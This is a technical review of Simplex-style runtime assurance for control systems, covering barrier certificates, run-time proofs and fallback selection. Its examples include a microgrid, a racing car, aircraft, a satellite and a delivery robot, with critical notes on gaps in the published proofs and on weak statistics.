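Suppose the rover drives straight at an obstacle, and let $h$ be the distance to the obstacle minus the required clearance and the braking distance. The rover is moving at 0.4 m/s, and a proposed action would accelerate it at 1.6 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. Using only the first derivative, the approximation predicts that $h$ will fall by 8 centimetres. It actually falls by 9.6 centimetres, and the error bound $\lambda$ exactly equals the 1.6-centimetre difference. The rover may therefore accelerate only if $h$ is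 greater than 9.6 centimetres.

The proof by Damare and colleagues has a small gap. They use $\hat h - \lambda$ as a lower bound on $h$ throughout the period, but the formula predicts $h$ only at the end, so $h$ could in principle fall below zero and recover within the period. Checking the minimum of the Taylor polynomial over the period would close this gap.

An earlier barrier-based design from 2017 computed all the states reachable in the next period before each decision. Damare and colleagues argue that evaluating a polynomial takes much less computation, although they did not time the two methods against each other. Their barrier certificates have 41 to 92 terms. If the check ran late, the decision module could safely switch to the fallback, because the previous check established that the current state is recoverable.

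They tested the condition on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The voltage at the solar panels' inverter had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the control period was 3.2 milliseconds. To measure how early the fallback takes over, they used a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch came after 127.4 periods on average, while the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The controller could therefore use about 84% of the range between the target voltage and the upper limit. Even a perfect condition might need some of the remaining margin of about three periods, because the fallback needs time to stop the voltage from rising.

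Under this rule, a well-trained neural controller kept its full performance because it never triggered a switch in 100 runs per network configuration. With only the solar panels connected, it settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states per configuration for small input disturbances that would make the neural controller fail, and found between five and eight. Each caused a violation when the neural controller acted alone, but none did when the fallback was available.

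The network ran on a computer off campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control period, so each command arrived one period late. The delay could worsen control, but it should not affect safety, because the decision module ran inside the simulator and could test each command against the current state.

The proof relies on a mathematical model whose voltages differed from the simulator's by up to 0.21%. The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), allows for this kind of error when its bound is known. It also covers systems with several modes, such as a battery that switches between charging and discharging, which the 2022 experiments avoided.

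### Certificates too large to verify in advance

Damare and colleagues also implemented a method that trains a neural network as the barrier certificate. This removes the restriction to polynomials, but the designer then has to verify the network. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, report that a recent tool needed 50 seconds to verify a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not finished after two hours.

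The monitor checks only the part of the network that matters in the near future instead of verifying all of it. It uses the limits on the policy's commands but no information about how the policy works.

1. From the current state, it computes a cone that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed horizon.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the policy continues.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the certificate is zero.
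4. It verifies the certificate around this point and then along the rest of the boundary inside the cone. If a condition fails, the fallback takes over.

Step 4 is fast because the network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of active neurons. On each piece, the conditions reduce to linear inequalities. The monitor moves from one piece to the next by changing the state of a single neuron.

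A check also takes time, and the system keeps moving while it runs. Suppose the monitor observes the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the fallback needs $h$ seconds of warning, for instance to stop a vehicle (here $h$ is a time, not a barrier certificate). Each check must cover the next $2\varepsilon + h$ seconds and finish within $\varepsilon$ seconds. Its result arrives up to $\varepsilon$ seconds after the observation and must remain valid for another $\varepsilon$ seconds until the next result, which leaves $h$ seconds of warning. If checks take longer than $\varepsilon$ seconds, the monitor can run several in parallel, but each must look further ahead.

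Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control period of 0.1 seconds. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a horizon of 20 seconds, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time. They warn that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where many pieces need verification and the fallback has the least time to react.

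The horizon strongly affects how often the monitor intervenes. For a faulty certificate with 16 layers, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. The cone includes commands the policy would never give, so the monitor can raise a warning even when the satellite would have stayed in the safe area. A long horizon can therefore take away much of the freedom that a large certificate was meant to provide. Once the monitor finds a violation, its verdict stays negative, so the designer needs a separate rule for returning control to the policy.

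### Proofs on demand for a racing car

Verification before deployment often covers only part of the region from which a fallback can actually recover. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) divides this region into known and unknown parts. Its system starts with a small known part and extends it at run time, but only where the main controller tries to go.

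Their main example is a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Formula 1 tracks at Spielberg and Silverstone. The car must stay on the road, and if it enters the outer 10% on either side, it must leave that strip within two time units. The main controller is conventional and follows waypoints along either the middle of the road or an optimised racing line. The fallback steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops.

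Before the race, a computation of about 20 minutes proves that the fallback is safe from the central part of the whole track. The car then repeats the following procedure in every control cycle:

1. Predict where the main controller's command would take the car. If this state lies in the known region, carry out the command.
2. Otherwise, draw a box around the predicted state and compute where the fallback would take every state in the box, cycle by cycle.
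3. If all these states end up in the known region or in sets that the computation has already passed through, add the new sets to the known region and carry out the command.
4. If some state becomes unsafe, or the computation reaches its limit on cycles, engage the fallback.

The test in step 1 takes about 10 milliseconds, and a proof takes less than a second. On the racing line, the car starts near the centre and moves towards the edge in a bend. When it first leaves the known region, the proofs succeed and it continues. Later it comes so close to the edge that a proof fails, and the fallback steers it back.

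The size of the box determines how much each proof can add. The table covers 7.5 laps, or 15,000 control cycles, and no region was verified in advance. The last column is based on the assumption that every handover followed a failed proof.

| Box size | Handovers to the fallback | Successful proofs | Share of proofs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 | 90% |
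| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 | 75% |

With the smallest boxes, the car was about to leave the known region about 3,070 times. Each time would have caused a handover to the fallback without run-time proofs, but only 123 did with them, less than 1% of all cycles. The comparison is inexact because a car that had fallen back the first time would have taken a different path afterwards. Larger boxes need fewer proofs, but the proofs fail more often because a single unsafe state rules out the whole box.

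In tests that started with the verified central region, most proofs happened during the first lap. Later laps needed about 40 proofs each because the car never returned to exactly the same starting position. Maderbacher and colleagues expect the number of proofs per lap to reach zero eventually.

A proof takes up to a hundred times as long as the simple test, which is too long for a real car to wait. The fallback therefore takes over while the proof continues in the background or offline. If the proof succeeds, the car may use the newly proven states on the next lap. A late proof causes an unnecessary handover but doesn't put the car in danger.

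The method also handles safety rules with deadlines. In a system of two connected water tanks, the level in the second tank may fall below 0.12 metres only if it rises to 0.3 metres within 30 time units. When the main controller never let in water, the fallback acted only at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline. When the main controller always let in too much, control switched rapidly between it and the fallback while the tanks were almost full. A stricter rule for returning control to the main controller, like that of Phan and colleagues, could prevent this.

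### Repairing the fallback

Proofs on demand can't extend the known region beyond the states from which the fallback can actually recover. In the 2025 version, Maderbacher and colleagues therefore also change the fallback. If it can't recover from a state, the system searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region.

They illustrate the idea with a number that must stay between −3 and 8. It rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each cycle, depending on its direction. The fallback corrects the direction only when the number is between −5 and 5. The region verified in advance is $[-1, 2]$. When the main controller is about to move the number from 2 to 4, a proof shows that the fallback can keep it safe from 4, and the region grows to $[-1, 4]$. At 6, the fallback would let the number keep rising past 8. A patch of two downward commands brings it back to 4, so the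 region grows to $[-1, 6]$. Another patch extends the region to $[-1, 8]$.

As with Fribourg's patterns and their intermediate sets, the enlarged region is controlled-invariant, and repeated repairs can bring it closer to the maximal controlled-invariant set. In effect, the designer gives the fallback some of the per-step rule's freedom, but only along the main controller's path.

For the racing car, Maderbacher and colleagues started with a fallback that could only stop the car, and only when it was near the centre line and pointing along the road. Each patch turns the car to one heading for a number of cycles and then to another. Twelve choices for each heading and four durations for the first turn give 576 candidates per state. Simulating ten laps with repairs took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so they recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

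### A stored plan instead of a verified fallback

A designer can also do without a verified fallback by checking a new emergency plan at every step, as in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021).

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, adds further commands to form a complete plan.
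3. The decision module checks whether the system would stay safe throughout the plan and forever after if it kept repeating the last command.
4. If so, the new plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because a new plan can replace the old one only after passing the check, and the remainder of a safe plan is also safe. Only the decision module and its model of the system have to be correct, so the two controllers can make any mistake without endangering the system.

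This design also tolerates delays. If a controller produces nothing or the check takes too long, the module follows the stored plan. If the plan runs out, the module can safely repeat the last command indefinitely. The main controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes the check in time.

The check can't simulate an infinite future, so the designer needs an argument for why the system stays safe after the plan ends. Mehmood and colleagues use one such argument for a group of robots that cross a circle and must keep 1.7 units apart. They accept a plan if the robots' final directions of travel don't cross, since the robots then move in straight lines. This condition doesn't quite guarantee safety, because two robots may travel along parallel lines only 1 unit apart, with the faster one behind, and come too close when it overtakes. This didn't happen in their tests. With 12 robots,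 the module used its stored plan ten times, and the smallest distance between robots was 1.724 units.

The condition for aircraft is sounder and requires every pair to be moving apart when the plan ends. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed and the distance between them is growing, it will keep growing. The second controller in this test uses neural networks adapted from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed for two aircraft and can fail with more.

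| Aircraft crossing a circle | Smallest distance with the networks alone | Smallest distance with checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The decision module required a distance of 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused long detours, while the checked plans allowed much more direct paths. A conventional Simplex design would have needed a proof for a system with 240 state variables.

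The aircraft example also shows how much computation it takes to check plans. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, one processor simulating all 15 aircraft in turn can cover only about seven seconds of flight for each, while one processor per aircraft could cover almost two minutes. The robots' plans were much easier to check because their equations are linear. Computing all possible future states of seven robots, even with disturbances, took about 2 milliseconds of their 300-millisecond control period.

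### Plans, policies and small regions

Black-box Simplex can accept states far outside a simple fallback's recoverable region. Mehmood and colleagues suggest plans that end in a region where a simple stable controller can take over. They note that using this controller as the only fallback would confine the system to that region, which may be small.

In the one-dimensional example with 20% growth, the fallback rule rejects a step to 2.8. Black-box Simplex could accept that step with a plan of two strong pushes, after which the weak fallback can take over. Allowing plans with up to $N$ strong pushes certifies the same states as growing the fallback's set from inside for $N$ steps.

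However, the boost converter has no safe plan that ends by repeating one command, because it leaves its safe set if the switch stays in either position. Mehmood and colleagues mention that a plan could instead end with a repeating sequence of commands, but they don't develop the idea. For the converter, this sequence could be one of Fribourg's switching patterns.

Model predictive shielding also checks at every step whether the system could still return to safety, but it simulates a fixed fallback instead of a new plan. The simulation must finish before the next decision. If it runs late, the shield can engage the fallback, because the last successful check showed that the fallback could return the system to safety from the current state.

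Because the fallback is fixed, this method can't certify states outside the fallback's recoverable region. In the one-dimensional example, a shield that simulates the weak fallback would reject the step to 2.8 no matter how far ahead it simulated.

A fixed fallback handles disturbances better than a stored plan because it chooses each command from the current state and can correct for them. Without that correction, the set of possible future states keeps growing along the plan. In the robot tests, Mehmood and colleagues found that uncertainty about the initial speeds alone made this set expand over time. A long plan may therefore fail the check even if a controller that measures the state at every step could keep the system safe.

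## A delivery robot that chooses between two verified fallbacks

If one fallback can recover from too few states, the designer can add a second that recovers from different ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex design of this kind for a delivery robot that follows a planned path along a sidewalk. The robot must stay within 1 metre of the path. Two verified fallbacks can each steer it back, and a decision module checks whether at least one could recover from the state the learned policy is about to reach.

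*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version with only one fallback, and estimated that fallback's region from 1,190,700 simulations instead of a proof. After each takeover, the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in those simulations. On a track with square corners, a deliberately undertrained network strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path on its own and 0.94 metres with the shield. The latter exceeded the maximum of 0.68 metres predicted from the simulations, which did not cover such sharp corners. The shield also reduced the average speed from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s, almost the fallback's own speed. The paper suggested a set of fallbacks as a possible improvement.

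### The robot and its fallbacks

The proofs in the 2026 design use two state variables: the robot's distance $e_y$ from the path, with a sign for the side, and the angle $e_\theta$ between its heading and the path's direction. If the robot drives at speed $v$ and turns at rate $\omega$, and the path has curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the radius of the bend), then

$$\dot e_y = v\sin e_\theta, \qquad \dot e_\theta = \omega - \frac{v\,\kappa\cos e_\theta}{1-\kappa e_y}.$$

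Both fallbacks use regulated pure pursuit, a standard method that steers in an arc towards a point further along the path and slows in tight bends. The slow fallback drives at up to 1 m/s and aims about 1.06 metres ahead on a straight path. The fast one drives at up to 1.5 m/s and aims about 1.26 metres ahead.

Jäger and colleagues chose these two fallbacks from 24 settings. The slow fallback had the most certified cells of any setting (752), and the fast one had the most of any setting with a speed of 1.5 m/s (664). Certifying one setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so all 24 would take about 40 hours.

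### Two offline stages

The first stage finds a small region around the path in which the fallback provably contracts, meaning that any two nearby states move closer together. The grid method for the power converter needed the same property, under the name incremental stability, in every mode. Here the fallback needs it only inside an ellipse (an ellipsoid if there are more variables):

$$\mathcal{E} = \{x : x^{\mathsf T} P x \le c\}, \qquad x = (e_y, e_\theta).$$

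The matrix $P$ determines the shape of the ellipse and $c$ its size. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the error dynamics under the fallback, and write $P = \Theta^{\mathsf T}\Theta$. The fallback contracts if the symmetric part of $\Theta J \Theta^{-1}$ is negative definite for every state in the ellipse and every curvature. The value $x^{\mathsf T} P x$ then falls over time, so the robot cannot leave the ellipse while the fallback is in control. The algorithm tries ten matrices $P$ and searches for the largest valid $c$ for each. It checks the condition with interval arithmetic and halves a box of states whenever the bounds are too loose.

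The ellipse covers only a small part of the states from which the fallback can recover. The second stage therefore looks for states outside the ellipse from which the fallback safely reaches it. It repeats the following steps for each range of curvature, for example 0.85 to 0.95 per metre:

1. Start with one cell that contains all states.
2. Compute a tube that encloses every path the robot could take from this cell in 3.5 seconds under the fallback.
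3. Keep the cell if the whole tube stays within 1 metre of the path and fits inside the ellipse at some moment. Record how long this took.
4. Otherwise, halve the cell and test both halves, up to a depth of ten.

The tubes use Taylor models, which describe a set by polynomials plus a bound on the error. These models follow curved sets more closely than boxes do, so they add less excess space at each step.

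### Regions that depend on the path ahead

A fallback that can recover in a left-hand bend may fail from the same state in a right-hand bend. A single region for every possible path would have to exclude this state even on a straight road. The decision module instead estimates which curvatures lie ahead and intersects only the regions for those:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{runtime}} = \bigcap_{k \in I} \mathcal{A}_k,$$

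where $\mathcal{A}_k$ is the set of certified cells for curvature range $k$, and $I$ contains the ranges that the robot could meet during a recovery. The fewer ranges lie ahead, the larger this region can be. A recovery of 3.5 seconds at 1.5 m/s covers about 5 metres, so the module needs to know the path that far ahead.

The module estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. With five waypoints on each side, it reacts quickly to a bend but also to noise, which causes unnecessary takeovers. With 30, it smooths out the noise but may underestimate a sharp bend and accept an unsafe command. Jäger and colleagues used five in idealised simulations and 30 in realistic simulations and on the robot.

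A state in the intersection may still be unsafe if the path's curvature moves from one range to another during the recovery, because each proof holds only if the curvature stays in one range until the robot reaches the ellipse. The earlier example with mode A, $(x, y) \to (2y, 0)$, and mode B, $(x, y) \to (0, 2x)$, in the square from −1 to 1 shows this problem if the environment chooses the mode. From $(0.4, 0.4)$, either mode alone safely reaches the origin in two steps, but B followed by A leads to $(0, 0.8)$ and then $(1.6, 0)$, which is outside the square.

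Jäger and colleagues state that the intersection guarantees recovery under such changes, but their argument does not rule out this case. Computing each tube for a curvature that may vary over all the ranges ahead would rule it out, but would probably make the region smaller.

### Taking over and handing back

The robot chooses a new command every 0.05 seconds. While the policy is in control, the module predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to. If at least one fallback's region for the path ahead contains that state, the module accepts the command and records that fallback. If both regions contain it, the module records the fallback with the shorter maximum recovery time. If neither does, the module switches to the fallback recorded at the previous check, which showed that this fallback can recover from the current state.

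During a recovery, the module may switch to the other fallback only if that fallback has a shorter maximum recovery time and its region contains the next predicted state. Each switch shortens the maximum recovery time, so the two fallbacks can't keep alternating. Jäger and colleagues also require that the delivery robot is already heading back towards the path.

The policy regains control once the state is inside the active fallback's ellipse, or inside a slightly smaller one if the designer wants a margin. The published algorithm does not check the policy's first command after it regains control. The robot can move at most 7.5 centimetres and turn by about 19 degrees in one period, so it probably stays in a certified region. Phan and colleagues' rule, which requires the first command to pass the test as well, would remove this doubt.

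### How this differs from choosing a mode at every step

The module can choose between fallbacks, but each fallback's guarantee covers a whole trajectory, not a single step. From a certified cell, the robot may pass through a cell that failed the test because some other state in it was unsafe. The certified cells therefore need not form a controlled-invariant set. This is safe as long as the fallback stays in control, because the tube from the first cell covers the rest of the recovery. But if a shield applied the per-step rule to these cells, the robot could reach a state from which no command leads to a certified cell. The designer could fix this by adding the tubes to the set, like the intermediate sets of Fribourg's switching patterns.

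The difference also affects how long the policy is without control. The per-step rule replaces one command at a time, but here the policy does not regain control until the robot reaches the ellipse. In simulations with both fallbacks, this took an average of 2.46 seconds, or about 49 periods.

Even so, a choice between fallbacks can certify as many states as a free choice of mode. In the one-dimensional example $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$, suppose there are two new fallbacks. One can only push down, with $u$ equal to 0, −0.4 or −1, and always picks the strongest push that does not take the state below zero. It recovers from every state in $[0, 5]$ but from no negative state. The other is its mirror image and recovers from every state in $[-5, 0]$. A shield that accepts a command if either fallback can recover from the next state can use all of $[-5, 5]$, the maximal controlled-invariant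 set. The gain depends on how different the fallbacks are. The robot's two fallbacks use the same steering method with different settings, so the second adds less.

### Simulations with an exact model

Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the equations from the proofs, on random paths of bends and straighter sections. The steering method from one of the fallbacks served as the policy, and a fault reversed its steering between seconds 2 and 5. They ran each set-up 1,000 times and predicted one step ahead.

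| Fallbacks | Speed | Mean deviation at takeover | Largest deviation at takeover | Largest deviation overall | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 1.0 m/s | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 0.982 m | 2.82 s |
| Fast only | 1.5 m/s | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 0.964 m | 2.34 s |
| Both | 1.5 m/s | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 0.967 m | 2.46 s |
| Both, without the heading condition | 1.5 m/s | 0.438 m | 0.678 m | 0.977 m | 2.41 s |

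The robot never went beyond 1 metre. With no violation in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3% per run.

The second fallback let the faulty policy drive slightly further from the path before the shield intervened. The mean deviation at takeover was 4.7 centimetres, or 12%, larger than with the fast fallback alone, which is the fair comparison because the robot drove at the same speed. The runs with only the slow fallback are harder to compare, since a robot at 1.5 m/s travels 2.5 centimetres further in each period than one at 1 m/s. The deviation at takeover also depends on the robot's angle and on the bend, so it measures the policy's freedom only indirectly.

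The reported recovery times reach 4.45 seconds, although every certified tube enters the ellipse within 3.5 seconds. The policy may have regained control only once the robot was well inside the ellipse, or the curvature may have changed during the recovery in a way the proofs did not cover.

### A longer prediction as a safety margin

The equations assume that the robot reaches the commanded speed and turning rate instantly. A real robot needs time to accelerate, and its wheels slip. In Gazebo, a simulator that includes wheel slip and sensor noise, predicting one step ahead was no longer enough to keep the robot within the limit. On a circle with a radius of 5 metres, it strayed up to 3.3 metres from the path with the fast fallback and 1.9 metres with the slow one. Predicting five steps ahead still allowed violations, but predicting ten steps, or half a second, kept the robot within the limit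 with either fallback. With both fallbacks available on a winding path, the largest deviation in ten runs was 0.894 metres.

Jäger and colleagues then tested the physical robot at a target speed of 1 m/s on circles with radii of about 5, 2 and 1.1 metres, again with injected steering faults. Each table entry gives the total number of safety violations, the total number of interventions and the largest deviation across the three circles.

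| Prediction | Slow fallback only | Fast fallback only | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 in 16 (11.4 m) | 9 in 20 (9.5 m) | 8 in 12 (10.8 m) |
| 5 steps | 13 in 24 (1.7 m) | 14 in 18 (2.3 m) | 9 in 16 (2.0 m) |
| 10 steps | 0 in 41 (0.94 m) | 0 in 45 (0.94 m) | 3 in 43 (1.11 m) |
| 15 steps | 0 in 25 (0.57 m) | 0 in 21 (0.68 m) | 0 in 24 (0.58 m) |

One-step prediction failed in every configuration. With ten-step prediction, each fallback was safe on its own, but using the two together led to two violations in 27 interventions on the largest circle and one in eight on the smallest. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to direct switches to the fast fallback during a recovery. Such a switch is safe only if the robot is in the fast fallback's region, so the switch depends on the same inaccurate model as the takeover.

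The numbers are small. If all three set-ups had the same failure rate, all three violations would still fall on the pair about 3.5% of the time. Seeing no violations at 15 steps is also weak evidence by itself, because a failure rate of 3 in 43 would produce none in 24 interventions about 18% of the time. The largest deviation fell from 1.11 to 0.58 metres, which is more convincing.

The extra five steps in this margin add a quarter of a second, in which the robot travels up to 25 centimetres at its target speed. In the idealised simulations, the second fallback had gained only 4.7 centimetres. If the pair needs 15 steps while a single fallback needs only ten, adding the second fallback may leave the policy with less freedom on the real robot than it had with one.

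The longer prediction also lacks a proof. The published rule checks only the last predicted state. With a one-step prediction, that is the state in which a fallback might have to take over, but with ten steps, a fallback may have to take over after the first, in a state the module never checked. A fault that steers the robot steadily away from the path usually makes the later state worse, so the check works as a margin in these tests. A robot that swings out and back within half a second could pass the check even if no fallback could recover it partway through. Checking every predicted state would prevent this.

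A sounder remedy would be to include the model error in the offline computation, as the one-dimensional example does with the uncertain growth factor. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits to the verified model, so that certified bounds replace the tuning.

### A neural policy on an urban route

In the last experiment, a neural network trained on recordings of manual driving drove the robot along an urban test track. With both fallbacks and a prediction of 12 steps, the largest deviation in each of the three runs was 0.374, 0.388 and 0.411 metres. The shield intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds, and only in the last sharp bend. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where breaks in the planned path triggered extra takeovers.

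The runs show that the shield can leave a competent policy in control almost all the time. Every run had the shield and both fallbacks available, so the experiment can't show whether the shield prevented an accident or whether the second fallback helped.

Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case was less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period but almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis. Unlike Maderbacher and colleagues' racing car, the robot never has to wait for a proof, but it can't handle curvatures outside the range chosen at design time.

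The method has so far handled only two state variables and one varying parameter. Halving cells takes much more computation as state variables are added, and each extra parameter, such as the robot's load, multiplies the number of ranges to certify.

### Larger libraries of fallbacks

Other recent designs choose among more fallbacks, usually with weaker guarantees. *A Multi-Layer Resilient Architecture for Autonomous Quadcopter Flight Under Environmental Uncertainties* (2025) uses a Simplex design at both the planning and control levels of a drone, with several algorithms to choose from. Jäger and colleagues note that a closely related 2026 design for bridge inspection has no proofs of safety or stability.

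*Policy Library CBF* simulates up to 66 fallbacks at every step. Each fallback that stays safe in its simulation limits which commands the policy may give. The filter picks the fallback that leaves the largest set of allowed commands, then applies the command in that set closest to the policy's. A fallback takes over only if none of the fallbacks leaves any allowed command.

The paper compared this rule with an obvious alternative, picking the fallback that least changes the policy's command. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100.

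| Simulated task | Best filter with one fallback | Several fallbacks, smallest change | Several fallbacks, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in hospital corridors | 14 | 1 | 86 |
| Car on black ice | 86 | 66 | 100 |
| Drone in a warehouse | 32 | 18 | 100 |
| Drone among moving spheres | 99 | 84 | 100 |

With the smallest-change rule, filters with several fallbacks did worse than the best single-fallback filter in every task. The paper suggests that this rule keeps the robot on its planned route until too little room is left to escape. In the hospital, stretchers filled the corridor and moved faster than the robot, so it had to wait in a side room. The single-fallback filters could only retrace the robot's route, so part of the gain there comes from having a suitable manoeuvre at all. The car task is a fairer comparison because its single-fallback filters used the same braking and lane-change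 manoeuvres as the library.

Adding fallbacks to the library also reduced failures in the warehouse, from 8 in 100 runs with four flight directions to none with 64, while the average computation time rose from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds. If some policy would keep the machine at least a distance $\gamma$ from every obstacle over the simulated period, a theorem guarantees that any fallback whose path always stays less than $\gamma$ from that policy's path is also safe. Narrow gaps make $\gamma$ smaller, so the library needs more fallbacks to include one that close.

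These guarantees normally cover only the simulated period, which ranged from 0.75 to 7.2 seconds in the tests. A lasting guarantee requires each fallback to end in a known invariant set, each simulation to give a valid barrier function, and the dynamics and obstacles to stay as modelled. In hardware tests, a rover with 50 fallbacks drove among three people for three minutes, and a drone with 20 fallbacks avoided up to 12 virtual obstacles. The drone's onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds per decision, more than a thousand times as long as the delivery robot's average, although the computers and tasks differ.

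### One command for several safe regions

Switching between fallbacks can make a machine's commands jump. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, avoid this by combining the regions of several fallbacks in one filter. Let $h_j(x)$ be a function that is at least zero in region $j$, and let $h_{\max}$ be the largest of these functions. In its simplest form, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

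$$\dot h_j \ge -\alpha(h_j) - \omega\,\rho(h_j - h_{\max})$$

for every region, where $\alpha$ limits how fast the state may approach the boundary. The function $\rho$ is zero at zero and positive elsewhere, and the filter can choose any $\omega \ge 0$. The last term relaxes the condition for every region except the one with the largest $h_j$. The state may therefore leave one region as long as it stays in another, and the union of the regions remains invariant.

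To make the filter's commands continuous, Ong and colleagues assume that wherever regions overlap, a single command satisfies the conditions for all of them. Two fallbacks that swerve to opposite sides may violate this assumption, but a switching shield could choose one of them. For regions found by simulation, they also assume that a path is safe between the points they check.

In one simulation, the filter had to keep a satellite's heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. With five fallbacks, each stabilising a different orientation, the satellite could follow a target along the edge of the safe range, which it could not do with only one fallback. In a second simulation, a spacecraft with very weak thrusters followed its planned orbit around an asteroid more closely when the filter combined several regions.

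### Choosing again or staying with one fallback

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) compared choosing a fallback once per emergency with choosing again at every step. They trained five neural fallbacks for a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches. Each fallback comes with a network that estimates how safe a state is under that fallback's control. Because these estimates can be too optimistic, the researchers checked them against simulations from 10,000 states and subtracted a margin large enough to cover about 94% of the errors. When none of the corrected estimates is positive for the policy's next state, the fallback with the highest corrected estimate takes over.

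Choosing again at every step led to violations in 2 of 50 runs, compared with 3 when the car kept its first choice until the emergency was over. The best single fallback had 1 violation, the worst had 11, and the policy without any fallback had 23. A difference of one run in 50 is too small to show that choosing again is safer. Choosing among fallbacks more clearly helps by protecting against a bad one when the designer doesn't know in advance which one is bad. This benefit matters less with verified fallbacks, where having several is useful because they recover from different states.
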